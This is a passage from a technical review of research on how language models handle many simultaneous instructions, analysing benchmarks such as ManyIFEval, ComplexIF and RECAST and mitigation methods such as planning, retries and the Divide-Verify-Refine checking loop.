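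*Instruction Capacity*, a survey that adds an experiment, argues for such a budget by analogy with human short-term memory, which psychologists estimate can hold about four meaningful units at once. The survey describes work by Gong and colleagues, who gave ChatGPT a standard memory test and found a limit similar to the human one. In the test, ChatGPT had to say whether each item matched the one n steps earlier. Gong and Zhang then trained small models on the same test. As n grew, the models spread their attention (the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next step) more widely, which may explain the limit.

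The paper also argues that ordinary tests can't measure this budget, because adding constraints changes the task. If A<sub>j</sub> is the set of answers that meet rule j, a correct answer must lie in all the sets at once:

$$A_1\cap A_2\cap\cdots\cap A_k$$

Each new rule can only shrink this set, as the sentence counts above did. Compatible rules keep the set from becoming empty, but it can still shrink. If the success rate falls, the model might therefore have reached the limit of its capacity, or the problem might just have become harder, as it would for a careful human writer.

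The experiment avoids this problem by using rules that never apply to the same part of the answer. The model receives a meaningless text and a list of replacements, such as writing "river" wherever the text has "lamp", and must produce the text with the replacements made. The correct answers form a product of separate choices, A<sub>1</sub> × A<sub>2</sub> × … × A<sub>k</sub>, one for each rule, so obeying one rule doesn't change the options for obeying the others.

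GPT-4o mini, the only model tested, made 95% of the replacements correctly with about 37 or 38 rules. When every word needed replacing, it achieved the same accuracy with only 18 or 19 rules. Requests averaged about 217 replacements each (642,430 across 2,958 requests), so at 95% accuracy a flawless answer would be very rare unless the errors were heavily concentrated in a few answers.

Accuracy fell as the number of rules grew, even though no rule could obstruct another in the answer. Of the studies discussed here, this one gives the clearest evidence that load can lower accuracy without interference. But GPT-4o mini is a small, older model, and looking up replacements is very different from writing to a word count. We can't tell from this result how much of the loss in ordinary requests comes from load.

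### Looking for interference in ordinary requests

Harada and colleagues vary the number of rules while keeping the task fixed, and the rules are compatible, so a decline in their tests can't come from harder tasks or outright contradictions. ManyIFEval tests writing, and a companion test gives the same 500 Python problems with one to six style rules. They tested ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

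In their most striking case, two models almost always kept a limit on line length when it was the only rule, but mostly broke it when given five other style rules as well. This looks like interference between the rules, because a general effect of having more rules to follow should not affect one rule so strongly.

One possible cause is the rule that requires an MIT License notice (a standard permission to reuse the code). The notice is usually laid out in lines of up to 78 characters, and the two characters that turn a line into a Python comment would push the longest past a limit of 79. The six-rule requests can't confirm this, because there are only six kinds of style rule, so the line limit always appears with the notice. The two-rule requests could confirm it by showing how often models keep to the limit when it is paired with each of the other rules.

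On average, which rules were present mattered less than how many there were. Harada and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to predict whether a model would follow all its rules at once. With only the number of rules as input, its predictions for the writing test were off by 4 percentage points at five rules and 2 at ten. Adding which rules were present reduced the error to 3 points at five rules and left it at 2 at ten. This evidence that the number matters more is not decisive, because the formula has a term for each rule but none for pairs of rules, and any two lists of ten rules drawn from 15 types are much alike.

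*ComplexIF* varies the number of constraints independently of the length of the conversation, which ranges from four to ten user turns. It tests fourteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and open models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 27B. All fourteen are older than the strongest models of autumn 2026.

Conversation length had no detectable effect. Models met a constraint from the opening turn as often as one stated just before the final answer, so forgetting doesn't explain their failures at these lengths. Forgetting may matter in longer conversations. *Instruction Capacity* reports that in SEQUOR, a test with 50 turns, accuracy on a single constraint fell by more than 11% from the first turn to the last.

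*ComplexIF* can't separate load from interference because the per-constraint rate didn't fall as constraints were added, so there was no drop to attribute to either. The filter for solvable tasks would also have removed many of the worst conflicts between constraints.

In VCIFBench, some constraints suffer much more in company than others. Xu, Wu and Chang compared pass rates in short and long lists of constraints, averaged over their ten models:

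| Constraint | Lists of up to three | Lists of six or more |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed closing words | 87.5% | 60.0% |
| Number of sentences | 90.0% | 70.0% |
| CSV, a plain-text table format | 80.0% | 61.4% |
| Output language | 87.5% | 73.7% |
| Leaving out certain content | 35.0% | 53.3% |
| Varied vocabulary | 44.0% | 60.0% |

More constraints seem to make a rule easier in the last two rows, probably because the long lists came with different videos and tasks. Xu, Wu and Chang warn that they didn't assign constraint types at random and that some pairs appear in few requests. The table therefore can't show whether the drop in fixed closings comes from the length of the list or from the particular constraints that accompany them.

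Their reading of the failed answers suggests that certain pairs of constraints are hard to satisfy together. When asked for a friendly tone or a persona, a model may add a greeting or a closing remark, which breaks a fixed opening or ending. A tight length limit makes it hard to include all the required details, and models tend either to overrun the limit or to leave a detail out. When an answer must avoid some content and also be in another language, the model may paraphrase the banned content.

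Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner comparison in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*. They asked models to rewrite texts and used formulas to measure reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They represent each text as a point with four coordinates between 0 and 1, and a request such as "much harder to read and slightly longer" as a direction and a distance. Each of the test's 2,048 requests calls for changes to three properties and leaves the fourth alone.

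If the model moves at an angle θ to the requested direction, the share of its movement that counts as a side effect is

$$\frac{\text{movement at right angles to the request}}{\text{total movement}}=\sin\theta$$

If a user asks only for text that is harder to read, and the model raises difficulty and formality by 0.3 each, the angle between the requested change and the actual change is 45 degrees and the score is 0.71. The median score for Llama 3.3 70B was 0.718, so in a typical rewrite the unwanted change was about as large as the wanted change. Part of the unwanted change comes from changing the requested properties in the wrong proportions. The researchers report similar results for other models, including versions of GPT up to GPT-4.1, o3-mini and Qwen3.

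In a test of only reading difficulty and formality, when Llama 3.3 70B was asked to make a text harder to read, it also made it more formal. It did worse when asked to change the two properties in opposite directions, such as harder to read but less formal, than in the same direction. Both kinds of request change the same two properties, so the number of properties can't explain the difference.

This is good evidence of interference, although the properties vary by degree and the test sets no threshold for passing. Reading difficulty is calculated from sentence length and syllables, and formality from the mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, so the formulas don't force the two to be linked. A model could learn the link from ordinary text, where difficult writing is often formal.

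### Damage to the task itself

Adding a rule can also make a model worse at the task itself. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, measured this by taking problems that a model had solved, extracting five properties from each correct answer, and giving the model the same problem again with those properties as constraints. For example, if the first solution had 120 words and contained "total", the constraints might include both. The model's first answer already solves the problem and meets every constraint, so the new request can be satisfied.

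The score is the share of these problems that the model solves again. Of 21 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall results, with 96.7% in mathematics, 92.6% in code and 85.0% on questions that require combining several facts. GPT-4.1 mini scored 94.3% in mathematics but only 50.8% in code.

Models would lose some accuracy even without constraints, because a model that has solved a problem once may fail on a reworded version. Qi and colleagues tested this on six models by paraphrasing math problems to match the length of the constrained versions. On average, the models solved 94.6% of the paraphrased problems and 89.4% of the constrained ones, so about half of the apparent loss in mathematics comes simply from changing the prompt. There is no such baseline for the larger losses in code.

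Qi and colleagues asked models to solve mathematics problems while including between one and 16 keywords from the original solution. Averaged across these keyword counts, eight models met more than 94% of the keyword constraints but solved only 84% of the problems. A test that checked only the keywords would have missed most of the decline in performance. Most of that decline came within the first five keywords, after which success levelled off. If each keyword took up an equal share of a fixed capacity, performance should have kept falling.

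The type of constraint also matters, at least in code. With a single constraint on keywords, the smaller models still solved 70.0% of the coding problems they had solved without constraints, compared with 87.4% with a single constraint on the structure of the answer. In mathematics, the gap between the most and least harmful types was only 2.9 points.

Attention to the constraints was also higher in failed mathematics answers than in successful ones, especially towards the end. Qi and colleagues suggest that this takes attention away from the reasoning. It could equally be a result of the failure, if a model returns to the constraints once its solution has gone wrong. A more ordinary explanation for the failures is that the constraints were harder than they looked. The first solution had 120 words by chance, whereas a model told to write exactly 120 has to control the length while solving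 the problem.

Harada and colleagues, by contrast, found that models' Python code passed its tests about as often with six style rules as with one. They used different rules from Qi and colleagues and counted all problems, so new successes could offset new failures. Qi and colleagues started from solved problems, so they could record only losses.

Mittal (2026), as summarized in *Instruction Capacity*, found that format rules and demanding tasks can each make the other harder. Adding a demanding task lowered compliance with format rules by 2% to 21%, and by up to 50% for rules about the end of the answer. For one model, a format rule cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 93% to 27%.

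## What RECAST-5 and RECAST-10 measure

Most of the tests described so far attach rules from a fixed list to a task, but RECAST takes its constraints from existing answers, much as Qi and colleagues did with solved problems. *UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the names RECAST-5 and RECAST-10 for the RECAST test requests with five and ten constraints. It scores models by RSR, the share of answers that meet every rule-based constraint in the request.

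RSR covers fewer constraints than the names RECAST-5 and RECAST-10 suggest. A language model judges most of the constraints, and those don't count towards RSR. Programs check an average of about 1.4 constraints per request in RECAST-5 and 2.8 in RECAST-10.

### From answers to requests

Guo and colleagues built RECAST mainly as training data, and *Instruction Capacity* describes it that way too. They started from Tülu 3 Persona IF, a public collection of about 30,000 requests and answers on subjects ranging from education and storytelling to finance and programming.

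Nine small programs, called extractors, search each answer for properties that a program can verify. For example, if an answer is valid JSON, an extractor inserts "json" into a template that asks for a certain format. Most rule types have several templates, so the same rule appears in different words. Nine templates set a maximum number of words, including "Stay within 200 words" and "200 words maximum".

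Properties such as tone and style need a language model to write and check the constraints. The model selects the types of constraint that suit the answer, writes specific ones (such as "Maintain a formal and academic tone"), and drops any that the answer doesn't meet.

A model then picks out the constraints that the original request lacks. Four models (GPT-4o, Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao 1.5 Pro) each rewrite the request to include them, then rank the rewrites to choose the best. They also write and rank new answers to the chosen request. The dataset, RECAST-30K, has 29,939 requests with an average of 13.4 constraints each, 4.8 of them rule-based. The whole process cost about $175 in model fees.

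The original answer shows that the rule-based constraints can all be met together, but the new answer may not meet them all, because the four models choose it by ranking, without running the programs. Two of those models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, later met every rule-based constraint in only 9.0% and 8.5% of the test requests with all their constraints. Many of the dataset's own answers therefore probably break some of their rules.

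Shi and colleagues print one RECAST request, for an email promoting a bakery's new line of artisan breads. It has five constraints:

- a warm tone that appeals to the community
- a mention of local ingredients
- about four or five short paragraphs
- the phrase "artisan breads" once
- the phrase "handmade bread" once

Programs check only the two phrases. A language model has to judge the third constraint, because RECAST's length templates count words and sentences but not paragraphs.

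An extractor presumably found each phrase once in the original email and turned that count into a rule. Qwen2.5 1.5B's answer used "artisan breads" twice and never used "handmade bread", and Shi and colleagues count both rules as broken, so "once" seems to mean exactly once. An email advertising artisan breads will tend to name them more than once, so that rule is awkward to follow, though the original email happened to satisfy it.

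### The nine rule types

The last column gives each type's share of the rule-based constraints in RECAST-5, from the statistics that Guo and colleagues publish for the test.

| Rule type | What the program checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword | a word or phrase appears a given number of times | 36.0% |
| Length | the number of words or sentences | 34.6% |
| Closing words | the answer ends with a given word or phrase | 12.2% |
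| Opening words | the answer begins with a given word or phrase | 11.4% |
| Format | the answer is JSON, a list, paragraphs or similar | 5.2% |
| All lowercase | no capital letters | 0.3% |
| No commas | no commas | 0.3% |
| All capitals | no lowercase letters | none |
| Language | the answer is in a given language | none |

Word-count rules set a maximum, a range or an approximate target. Only sentence-count rules can also require an exact number. The published definitions of three rule types are mixed up (the one for "no commas" requires numerical patterns), but the templates make clear what each type means.

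The paper lists language as a rule-based type, but the test's statistics count every language constraint as model-based, along with about a third of the length constraints and more than four fifths of the format constraints. RSR therefore leaves out some constraints that a program could have checked.

### Four levels and three scores

Guo and colleagues built the test from 500 requests drawn at random from those in RECAST-30K with at least 15 constraints. Each request appears at four levels. Level 1, called RECAST-5, has five constraints. Level 2, called RECAST-10, keeps those and adds five more. Level 3 has 15, and level 4 has all of the request's constraints, between 16 and 32.

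As in ManyIFEval, the tasks are the same at every level, so harder tasks can't explain a decline. But the wording changes, because models rewrite the request separately for each level.

Let D be the set of test requests, y the answer to request x, and f the verifier, which returns 1 or 0. If R(x) is the set of rule-based constraints in the request, then

$$\text{RSR}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\;\prod_{c\in R(x)} f(x,y,c)$$

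MSR, the Model-based Constraint Satisfaction Rate, is calculated the same way for the model-based constraints, which GPT-4o usually judges. OSR, the Overall Constraint Satisfaction Rate, covers both kinds together. If GPT-4o accepted the bakery email's tone, local ingredients and paragraphs, the email would count as a success for MSR but not for RSR or OSR.

The paper's formula also divides each product by the number of constraints. This division must be a misprint, because with it a perfect answer to five constraints would score only 0.2, and no model could reach the 96% MSR that the paper reports for Qwen3 235B.

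In 2025, Guo and colleagues tested nine models that had not received RECAST training, all of which are now old. The table gives each model's RSR at each level, in percent, followed by the average they used to rank the models.

| Model | 5 | 10 | 15 | All | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.5 | 21.0 | 16.5 | 20.0 | 39.75 |
| Qwen3 235B | 25.5 | 13.5 | 12.0 | 7.0 | 37.13 |
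| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.0 | 14.5 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 35.50 |
| GPT-4o | 24.5 | 15.0 | 7.5 | 9.0 | 34.46 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 23.5 | 16.5 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 33.38 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.5 | 10.0 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 31.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.5 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 27.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.5 | 12.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 26.46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.0 | 14.5 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 24.75 |

Shi and colleagues reported more scores in 2026, but only for small, older models. Without steering, Llama 3.2 1B had an RSR of 12.9% on RECAST-5 and 5.6% on RECAST-10, and Qwen2.5 1.5B had 11.0% and 5.0%. Qwen2.5 7B had 21.5% and 10.4%, close to the 21.5% and 12.5% that Guo and colleagues found, so the two groups appear to have scored answers similarly.

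Newer models would probably score higher on RECAST. On *IFHierBench* (2026), a different test in which constraints are nested inside one another, GPT-5.5 met every constraint in 53.7% of prompts and Claude Opus 4.6 in 42.8%, compared with 15.5% for DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025. Those figures can't be converted into RECAST scores, partly because some causes of RECAST's low scores are specific to that test.

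### The published average

Guo and colleagues describe Gemini 2.5 Pro's 39.75% as its average satisfaction rate. It is the mean of twelve numbers, three scores at each of four levels:

| Constraints | MSR | RSR | OSR | MSR × RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.5% | 25.5% | 22.0% | 23.3% |
| 10 | 87.5% | 21.0% | 19.0% | 18.4% |
| 15 | 79.0% | 16.5% | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| All | 68.5% | 20.0% | 13.5% | 13.7% |

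MSR supplies 68% of the total. Gemini met every constraint in an average of only 16.9% of requests across the levels, less than half the published average.

A model can also have a higher average without following rules much better. DeepSeek-V3's average is almost 11 points higher than Llama 3.3 70B's, but their mean RSR is nearly the same (14.0% and 13.6%). The difference comes almost entirely from the constraints that GPT-4o judged.

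The product in the last column of the table is what OSR would be if meeting the rule-based constraints were independent of meeting the model-based ones. Across all nine models and four levels, it differs from the actual OSR by 0.7 points on average and never by more than 2.3.

This is a weak test of independence at level 1, where Gemini's high MSR forces its OSR to lie between 17.0% and 25.5%. At level 4, its OSR could lie anywhere from zero to 20.0%, so the match there is stronger evidence. Refusals and cut-off answers, which explained much of the clustering in Vasileva's results, seem to have been rare here. They would tend to break both kinds of constraint at once and push OSR above the product.

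### Counting the rules that programs check

The number of rule-based constraints at each level follows from the test's published statistics. Closing words are always rule-based. In RECAST-5 they make up 3.29% of all constraints and 12.18% of the rule-based ones, so the rule-based share must be

$$\frac{3.29}{12.18}\approx 27\%$$

or 1.35 constraints out of five. The same calculation for the whole of RECAST-30K gives 36.1%, in line with the reported 4.8 out of 13.4 (35.8%).

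If every request at a level carried the average number n of rules, and a model met each one independently with probability p, RSR would be p<sup>n</sup>. Solving for p gives a rough pass rate per rule, shown here for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Constraints | Rule-based share | Rules per request | RSR | Implied rate per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27% | 1.4 | 25.5% | 36% |
| 10 | 28% | 2.8 | 21.0% | 57% |
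| 15 | 28% | 4.2 | 16.5% | 65% |
| All | 27% | about 5 | 20.0% | about 72% |

(The number of rules in the last row is less certain. It assumes that the two all-lowercase constraints found at the lower levels are still the only ones.)

The estimate implies that the rate at which Gemini follows each rule doubles as the number of rules grows, whereas Vasileva and Harada and colleagues found that models follow each rule less reliably when there are more of them. Gemini is unlikely to have improved with more rules, so the assumptions behind the estimate are probably wrong.

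Gemini scored 25.5% on RECAST-5 and 21.0% on RECAST-10, which has about twice as many rules per request. If failures were independent, its RECAST-10 score would be roughly the square of its RECAST-5 score, or 6.5%. One likely reason the actual score is higher is that failures cluster on harder requests, while responses to easy requests still satisfy the extra rules.

Another reason is that some RECAST-5 requests contain no rule-based constraints. In the distribution that Guo and colleagues plot for this level, requests have between zero and four rules, and no bar reaches 200 requests. There are about 675 rules in total. The fewest requests would be left without a rule if 199 requests had one rule each, another 199 had two, and 26 had three. That covers 424 of the 500 requests, so at least 76, or 15%, have no rule for a program to check.

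These requests don't seem to have been counted as successes, although the formula implies they should be, since there is nothing to fail. If they had been, no model could have scored much below 15%, yet Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 11.0%. They don't seem to have been left out either, because nearly all of the RECAST-5 and RECAST-10 scores that Shi and colleagues report correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 498.

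The remaining possibilities are that these requests count as failures, or that the programs check more constraints than the published statistics include. If the requests count as failures, even a perfect model would score no more than about 85% on RECAST-5, and Gemini's rate per rule there would be just under half instead of 36%.

### Why the scores are so low

Half is still a poor rate for simple rules. GPT-4 did much better on IFEval's rules in 2023, and the contrast also holds within a single model. Guo and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B, after fine-tuning on RECAST-30K, met every rule in 76.3% of IFEval prompts but had an RSR of only 21.0% on RECAST-5. IFEval prompts have one to three rules each, so the number of rules can't explain the gap. The IFEval figure uses loose scoring, but loose scoring made little difference for GPT-4.

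Exact lengths are hard for models to produce, but they can't fully explain the failures. RECAST-5 has about 234 rule-based length constraints for 500 requests, so length could cause at most 47% of the requests to fail. If another sixth fail because they have no rules, the total is at most 64%, which is still below Gemini's failure rate of 74.5%. Most of the length templates also don't require an exact number.

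Keyword counts probably do as much damage. They are the most common rule type, and the bakery email suggests that the program accepts only the exact number of mentions. Some templates are poorly worded for such a strict check. A reader could easily take one of the paper's sample constraints, 'Incorporate 1 "The Civil Rights Act of 1964" into your answer', as a request for at least one mention.

Approximate lengths with no stated tolerance raise a similar problem, and required closing words may too. If a request says to end with the word "HARMONY" and the model adds a full stop, the result depends on whether the program ignores punctuation.

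Rules can also lose their precision when models rewrite them as part of the request. Guo and colleagues list completeness among the criteria for choosing a rewrite, but the prompt they print for this step mentions only clarity and fluency and doesn't include the constraints. A version that turned "use 'artisan breads' 1 times" into "mention our artisan breads" could therefore be ranked first, and the model would never see the rule that the program later applies. Human experts agreed with the models' choice of rewrite 94.6% of the time, but they also judged only clarity and fluency.

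The narrow spread of scores on RECAST-5 fits these explanations. Qwen2.5 72B is only 2 points ahead of the 7B version, and seven of the nine models score between 21.5% and 25.5%. If following the rules were the main difficulty, the stronger models should lead by more. But Gemini's 20.0% at level 4 is more than twice the next best score, so RSR does reflect some real differences in ability. Pass rates for each rule type and a check of which rules survive the rewriting would show how much of the failure comes from the models.

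The model-based scores are high for related reasons. Gemini's MSR of 91.5% on RECAST-5 covers an average of 3.65 constraints, so it implies a rate of about 98% per constraint. Guo and colleagues conclude that rule-based constraints are harder than model-based ones, but the two kinds also differ in what they ask for and how they are checked. When constraints are read off an existing answer, some describe features that almost any good answer would share, such as the topic, and these mostly go to the judge. Incidental features, such as the answer's last word, are mostly checked by programs. Harada and colleagues also found that GPT-4o is a lenient judge of long lists of constraints.

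### Sample size and overlap with the training data

The test has 500 requests, but the scores for the nine models can't come from all of them, since 25.5% of 500 would be 127.5 answers. Every score in the table is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests that Guo and colleagues used 200 requests. With 200 requests, a score of 25.5% has a 95% margin of error of about ±6 points, which is larger than most of the differences between models on RECAST-5.

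Chance can also explain why four of the nine models have a higher RSR at level 4 than at level 3, even though level 4 keeps all the earlier rules and adds more. Gemini's rise from 16.5% to 20.0% is seven answers, from 33 to 40. GPT-4o went from 15 to 18, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 11 to 13, and Qwen2.5 7B from 7 to 10. Level 4 adds only about one rule per request, and the new wording may have made some of the old rules clearer.

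A more serious problem is that models trained on RECAST may have seen the test requests. These requests come from RECAST-30K, and Guo and colleagues don't say that they removed them before training. If they didn't, a model fine-tuned on the dataset has seen the same tasks, probably with the full list of constraints and a sample answer. The steering method of Shi and colleagues was also trained on RECAST data. The possible overlap doesn't affect the scores of the nine models in the table, but it could explain any gain from RECAST training that doesn't also appear on tests from other sources.

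## Prompting, checking and retrying

A user who can't retrain a model or change its activations can still change the prompt by defining the rules more exactly, listing them in a different order, giving worked examples or asking for a plan. The user can also have the model reason before it answers, revise a draft, or write several answers for a program to choose from. The software that picks each token can also block tokens that would break a rule.

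Vasileva tested planning, revision and retries, each on three models. If models fail because they are unreliable on individual rules, reorganizing the prompt should help little, while extra attempts should help up to a point. The threshold in the results below is the smallest number of constraints at which a model's joint rate falls below 50%.

### Asking for a plan

Claude 4.7 Opus, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered prompts that told them to plan before writing. In a control run, they had the same token budget but no planning instruction. The fitted per-constraint rates were almost the same:

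$$\text{without a plan: } 93.0\%\times 0.948^{\,k-1}\qquad \text{with a plan: } 90.2\%\times 0.952^{\,k-1}$$

At eight constraints, both formulas give 64%. The threshold rose for some models and fell for others, including the strongest. Two models always wrote the plan and the third wrote it 56% of the time, so the models weren't simply ignoring the instruction.

However, Claude 4.7 Opus and DeepSeek V4 Pro already write long reasoning before they answer, so they may have been planning even without the prompt. Planning might still help a model that normally answers immediately.

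A larger output budget helped more than planning. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's threshold from three constraints to five without a planning instruction. It also slowed the decline in the model's per-constraint rate seven times as much as planning did for any model. Before rewriting a prompt, it is therefore worth checking whether the model is running out of tokens.

### The order of the rules

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested whether models do better when the hardest rules come first. They combined 200 tasks with ten sets of seven constraints and put each set in twelve different orders. They defined a rule type's difficulty by how often the model broke it, and scored each order by

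$$\frac{\text{pairs with the harder rule first}-\text{pairs with the easier rule first}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The score is 1 when the constraints run from hardest to easiest and −1 when they run from easiest to hardest. Zeng and colleagues also tried giving the task first and then adding the constraints one at a time over a conversation. They scored only the final answer. The table shows Llama 3 8B's pass rates in percent.

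| Rule type | One request, easiest first | One request, hardest first | Conversation, easiest first | Conversation, hardest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 27.5 | 30.0 | 62.6 | 44.1 |
| Language of the answer | 28.2 | 67.1 | 64.0 | 70.9 |
| No commas | 23.3 | 53.1 | 54.2 | 69.6 |
| Format | 71.1 | 78.0 | 21.6 | 81.4 |
| Start and end of the answer | 62.9 | 57.4 | 10.8 | 72.6 |
| Added content, such as a postscript | 81.2 | 74.6 | 16.6 | 87.2 |
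| Per-constraint rate, all types | 53.3 | 61.0 | 44.5 | 70.7 |
| Joint rate | 2.0 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 4.0 |

In a single request, putting the hardest rules first raised the per-constraint rate by almost 8 points and the joint rate by less than 2. Nearly two thirds of the per-constraint gain came from the language and comma rules, which make up a seventh of the constraints.

The effect was larger in conversations because models tended to follow the most recent rules and lose the earlier ones. The model often dropped the easy rules if they came first, while revising its answer for the later ones, but usually followed them if they came last, though length suffered somewhat.

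Vasileva cites this work as showing that order changes performance by up to 25%, but that figure applies only to conversations. In Vasileva's own test of single requests, a rule's position in the list had almost no correlation with success. Both results can be true because Vasileva shuffled the rules and measured whether rules in general succeed more often near the beginning or the end, so gains for some types of rule could cancel losses for others. Vasileva did not compare a hardest-first list with an easiest-first one.

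The models also differ in age. Zeng and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024, and in single requests their larger model, Llama 3 70B, did clearly better with the hardest rules first only when it had nine rules to follow. The newer models in *ComplexIF* followed rules from the first turn of a conversation as often as rules from the last. Putting the hardest rules first takes no extra effort, but there is little reason to expect it to help much with a current model.

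### Reasoning before answering

A model that drafts and counts in its reasoning can still get the final answer wrong. In one of Vasileva's examples, the rule required seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Claude 4.7 Opus drafted sentences, counted their words and corrected several of them, but its final sentences had 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9 words, so two of the three pairs that should have matched were off by one. Llama 3.1 405B, with no visible reasoning, met the rule by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order at the end, although the repetition made the essay strange.

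*When Thinking Fails* (2025) compared answers with and without reasoning on all 541 IFEval prompts and more than 1,000 prompts from ComplexBench, another test with several constraints per request. Reasoning fixed some violations and caused others. The paper's explanation for the new violations is that reasoning shifts the model's attention away from the constraints.

This seems to conflict with Qi and colleagues, who found more attention to constraints in failed answers than in successful ones. But they counted an answer as failed when the mathematics was wrong, whereas *When Thinking Fails* looked at broken constraints. Attending to constraints could plausibly help a model satisfy them while making it worse at the task itself. Qi and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that models that reason step by step often follow instructions less well.

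Reasoning may also fail to help if the model only restates the rules in its own words without working out how to satisfy them together. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by training models to reason better about such requests. It builds the training data from real user requests, adding random combinations of constraints that programs or language models can check.

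The direct comparisons are from 2025, and reasoning models have improved a great deal since. Some of the apparent harm from reasoning in newer tests, such as Vasileva's, comes from tight output limits. A fair test today would run the same model with and without reasoning and allow enough tokens to finish in both cases.

### Why retries repeat the same failure

If a model meets every rule with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

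$$1-(1-p)^5$$

A model that succeeds on a third of single attempts would succeed 87% of the time with five attempts. That gain of about 53 points is the largest the formula gives for five attempts at any single-attempt success rate.

Vasileva had three models answer each prompt five times and counted a success if any answer met every constraint. The table gives the largest gain in joint rate for each model.

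| Model | Observed gain | Gain if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 22 points | 53 points |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 22 points | 54 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24 points | 51 points |

The models nearly always worded their five answers differently, but they kept failing the same prompts.

The formula goes wrong because it assumes that every prompt is equally hard. Suppose a model has no chance of passing 44 prompts out of 100 and a 60% chance of passing each of the other 56. It passes about 34 on the first attempt. With five attempts at each prompt, it passes about 55, because it eventually passes nearly all of the 56 but none of the 44. The gain is about 22 points, as in the test.

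Some models cannot follow some rules. Grok 4.1 never met an exact character count, even when that was the only rule, so five more attempts at a prompt with that rule would be wasted.

Vasileva argues that this doesn't contradict the finding that failures within an answer are nearly independent. Suppose a model always fails exact character counts and always includes required words. Knowing whether it followed one rule doesn't help predict whether it followed the other, so the two outcomes are uncorrelated. But if a prompt requires an exact character count, every attempt will fail.

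Retries are still useful. In this test, they raised the threshold by one or two constraints, but they cost five times as much, and the user needs a verifier to find the answer that passed.

### Checking and revising

Revising an answer has an advantage over starting again, because the model can keep what already works. Vasileva gave each model its own answer back and told the model to check and correct it. The joint rate rose by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, and didn't change for Claude 4.7 Opus. Vasileva suggests that revision fixes answers that were close to passing, which would help the least reliable model most. DeepSeek V4 Pro also left out the answer tags more than a quarter of the time, so part of its gain may come from a second chance to supply them. The comparison is rough, since some of the second attempts produced no answer.

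To correct its own answer, a model has to detect what is wrong with it. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Verify-Refine*, showed three small models an answer and a constraint and asked whether the answer met it. The models were right 53% to 57% of the time, little better than guessing. *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM* (2024) had already split this work into steps, though its method still depends on a model's judgment. One model lists the constraints, a critic model identifies which ones the answer breaks, and the answer is revised until the critic finds no violations or a limit is reached.

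Divide-Verify-Refine (DVR) replaces the critic with programs where it can:

1. The model splits the request into single constraints. For each one it picks a tool from a fixed set and fills in the details, such as "bullet points, 4".
2. The model writes an answer and the tools check it. A tool that finds a violation returns a message such as "The response only contains 2 bullet points. 2 more bullet points should be added."
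3. The model revises the answer to fix one broken constraint at a time. Its prompt includes earlier successful repairs of the same kind of constraint.
4. The tools check the new version, and the loop continues for up to five attempts. The system saves each successful repair as an example for later requests.

Most of the tools are short Python scripts. GPT-4o wrote scripts for all 21 constraint types in the main test, and 20 worked correctly. The other accepted a blank title.

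Zhang and colleagues compared DVR with simpler methods on 6,000 requests carrying one to six constraints. The table shows the joint rate with six.

| Method | What the model learns about its answer | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | nothing | 25.3% | 6.3% |
| Reflexion | its own criticism | 25.7% | 5.8% |
| Rejection sampling | nothing, but tools choose among several answers | 36.3% | 6.8% |
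| ReAct | whether the whole answer passes | 37.2% | 10.7% |
| CRITIC | which constraints it broke | 43.2% | 18.1% |
| DVR | what is wrong and how to fix it, with examples | 49.6% | 23.4% |

More specific feedback gave better results, and the model's own criticism was almost useless. The rejection sampling scores also support Vasileva's finding about retries. Five independent attempts would have raised Llama 3.1 8B to 77% and Mistral 7B to 28%, although errors in choosing tools may explain part of the shortfall.

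The feedback helped most when it identified the exact mistake. Mistral 7B followed the ban on commas 24% of the time by itself and 73% with DVR, which told it where the commas were. Compliance with length rules also rose, from 69% to 84% for Llama 3.1 8B, but they remained the hardest type to follow.

All the methods in the table started from prompts with five worked examples, which may matter a good deal. In another experiment without examples, Zhang and colleagues report a joint rate of 6.3% for Llama 3.1 8B with six constraints, compared with 25.3% in the table. They may have used a different version of the model, so the examples may not explain the whole gap.

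### Why DVR does badly on RECAST

DVR nearly doubled Llama 3.1 8B's joint rate in its creators' test. But when Guo and colleagues ran it on RECAST, Llama 3.1 8B scored lower with DVR than without it at all four levels, and Qwen2.5 7B did so at three. The table gives RSR in percent.

| Model | 5 | 10 | 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.5 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with DVR | 14.0 | 9.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
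| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.5 | 12.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B with DVR | 11.0 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 |

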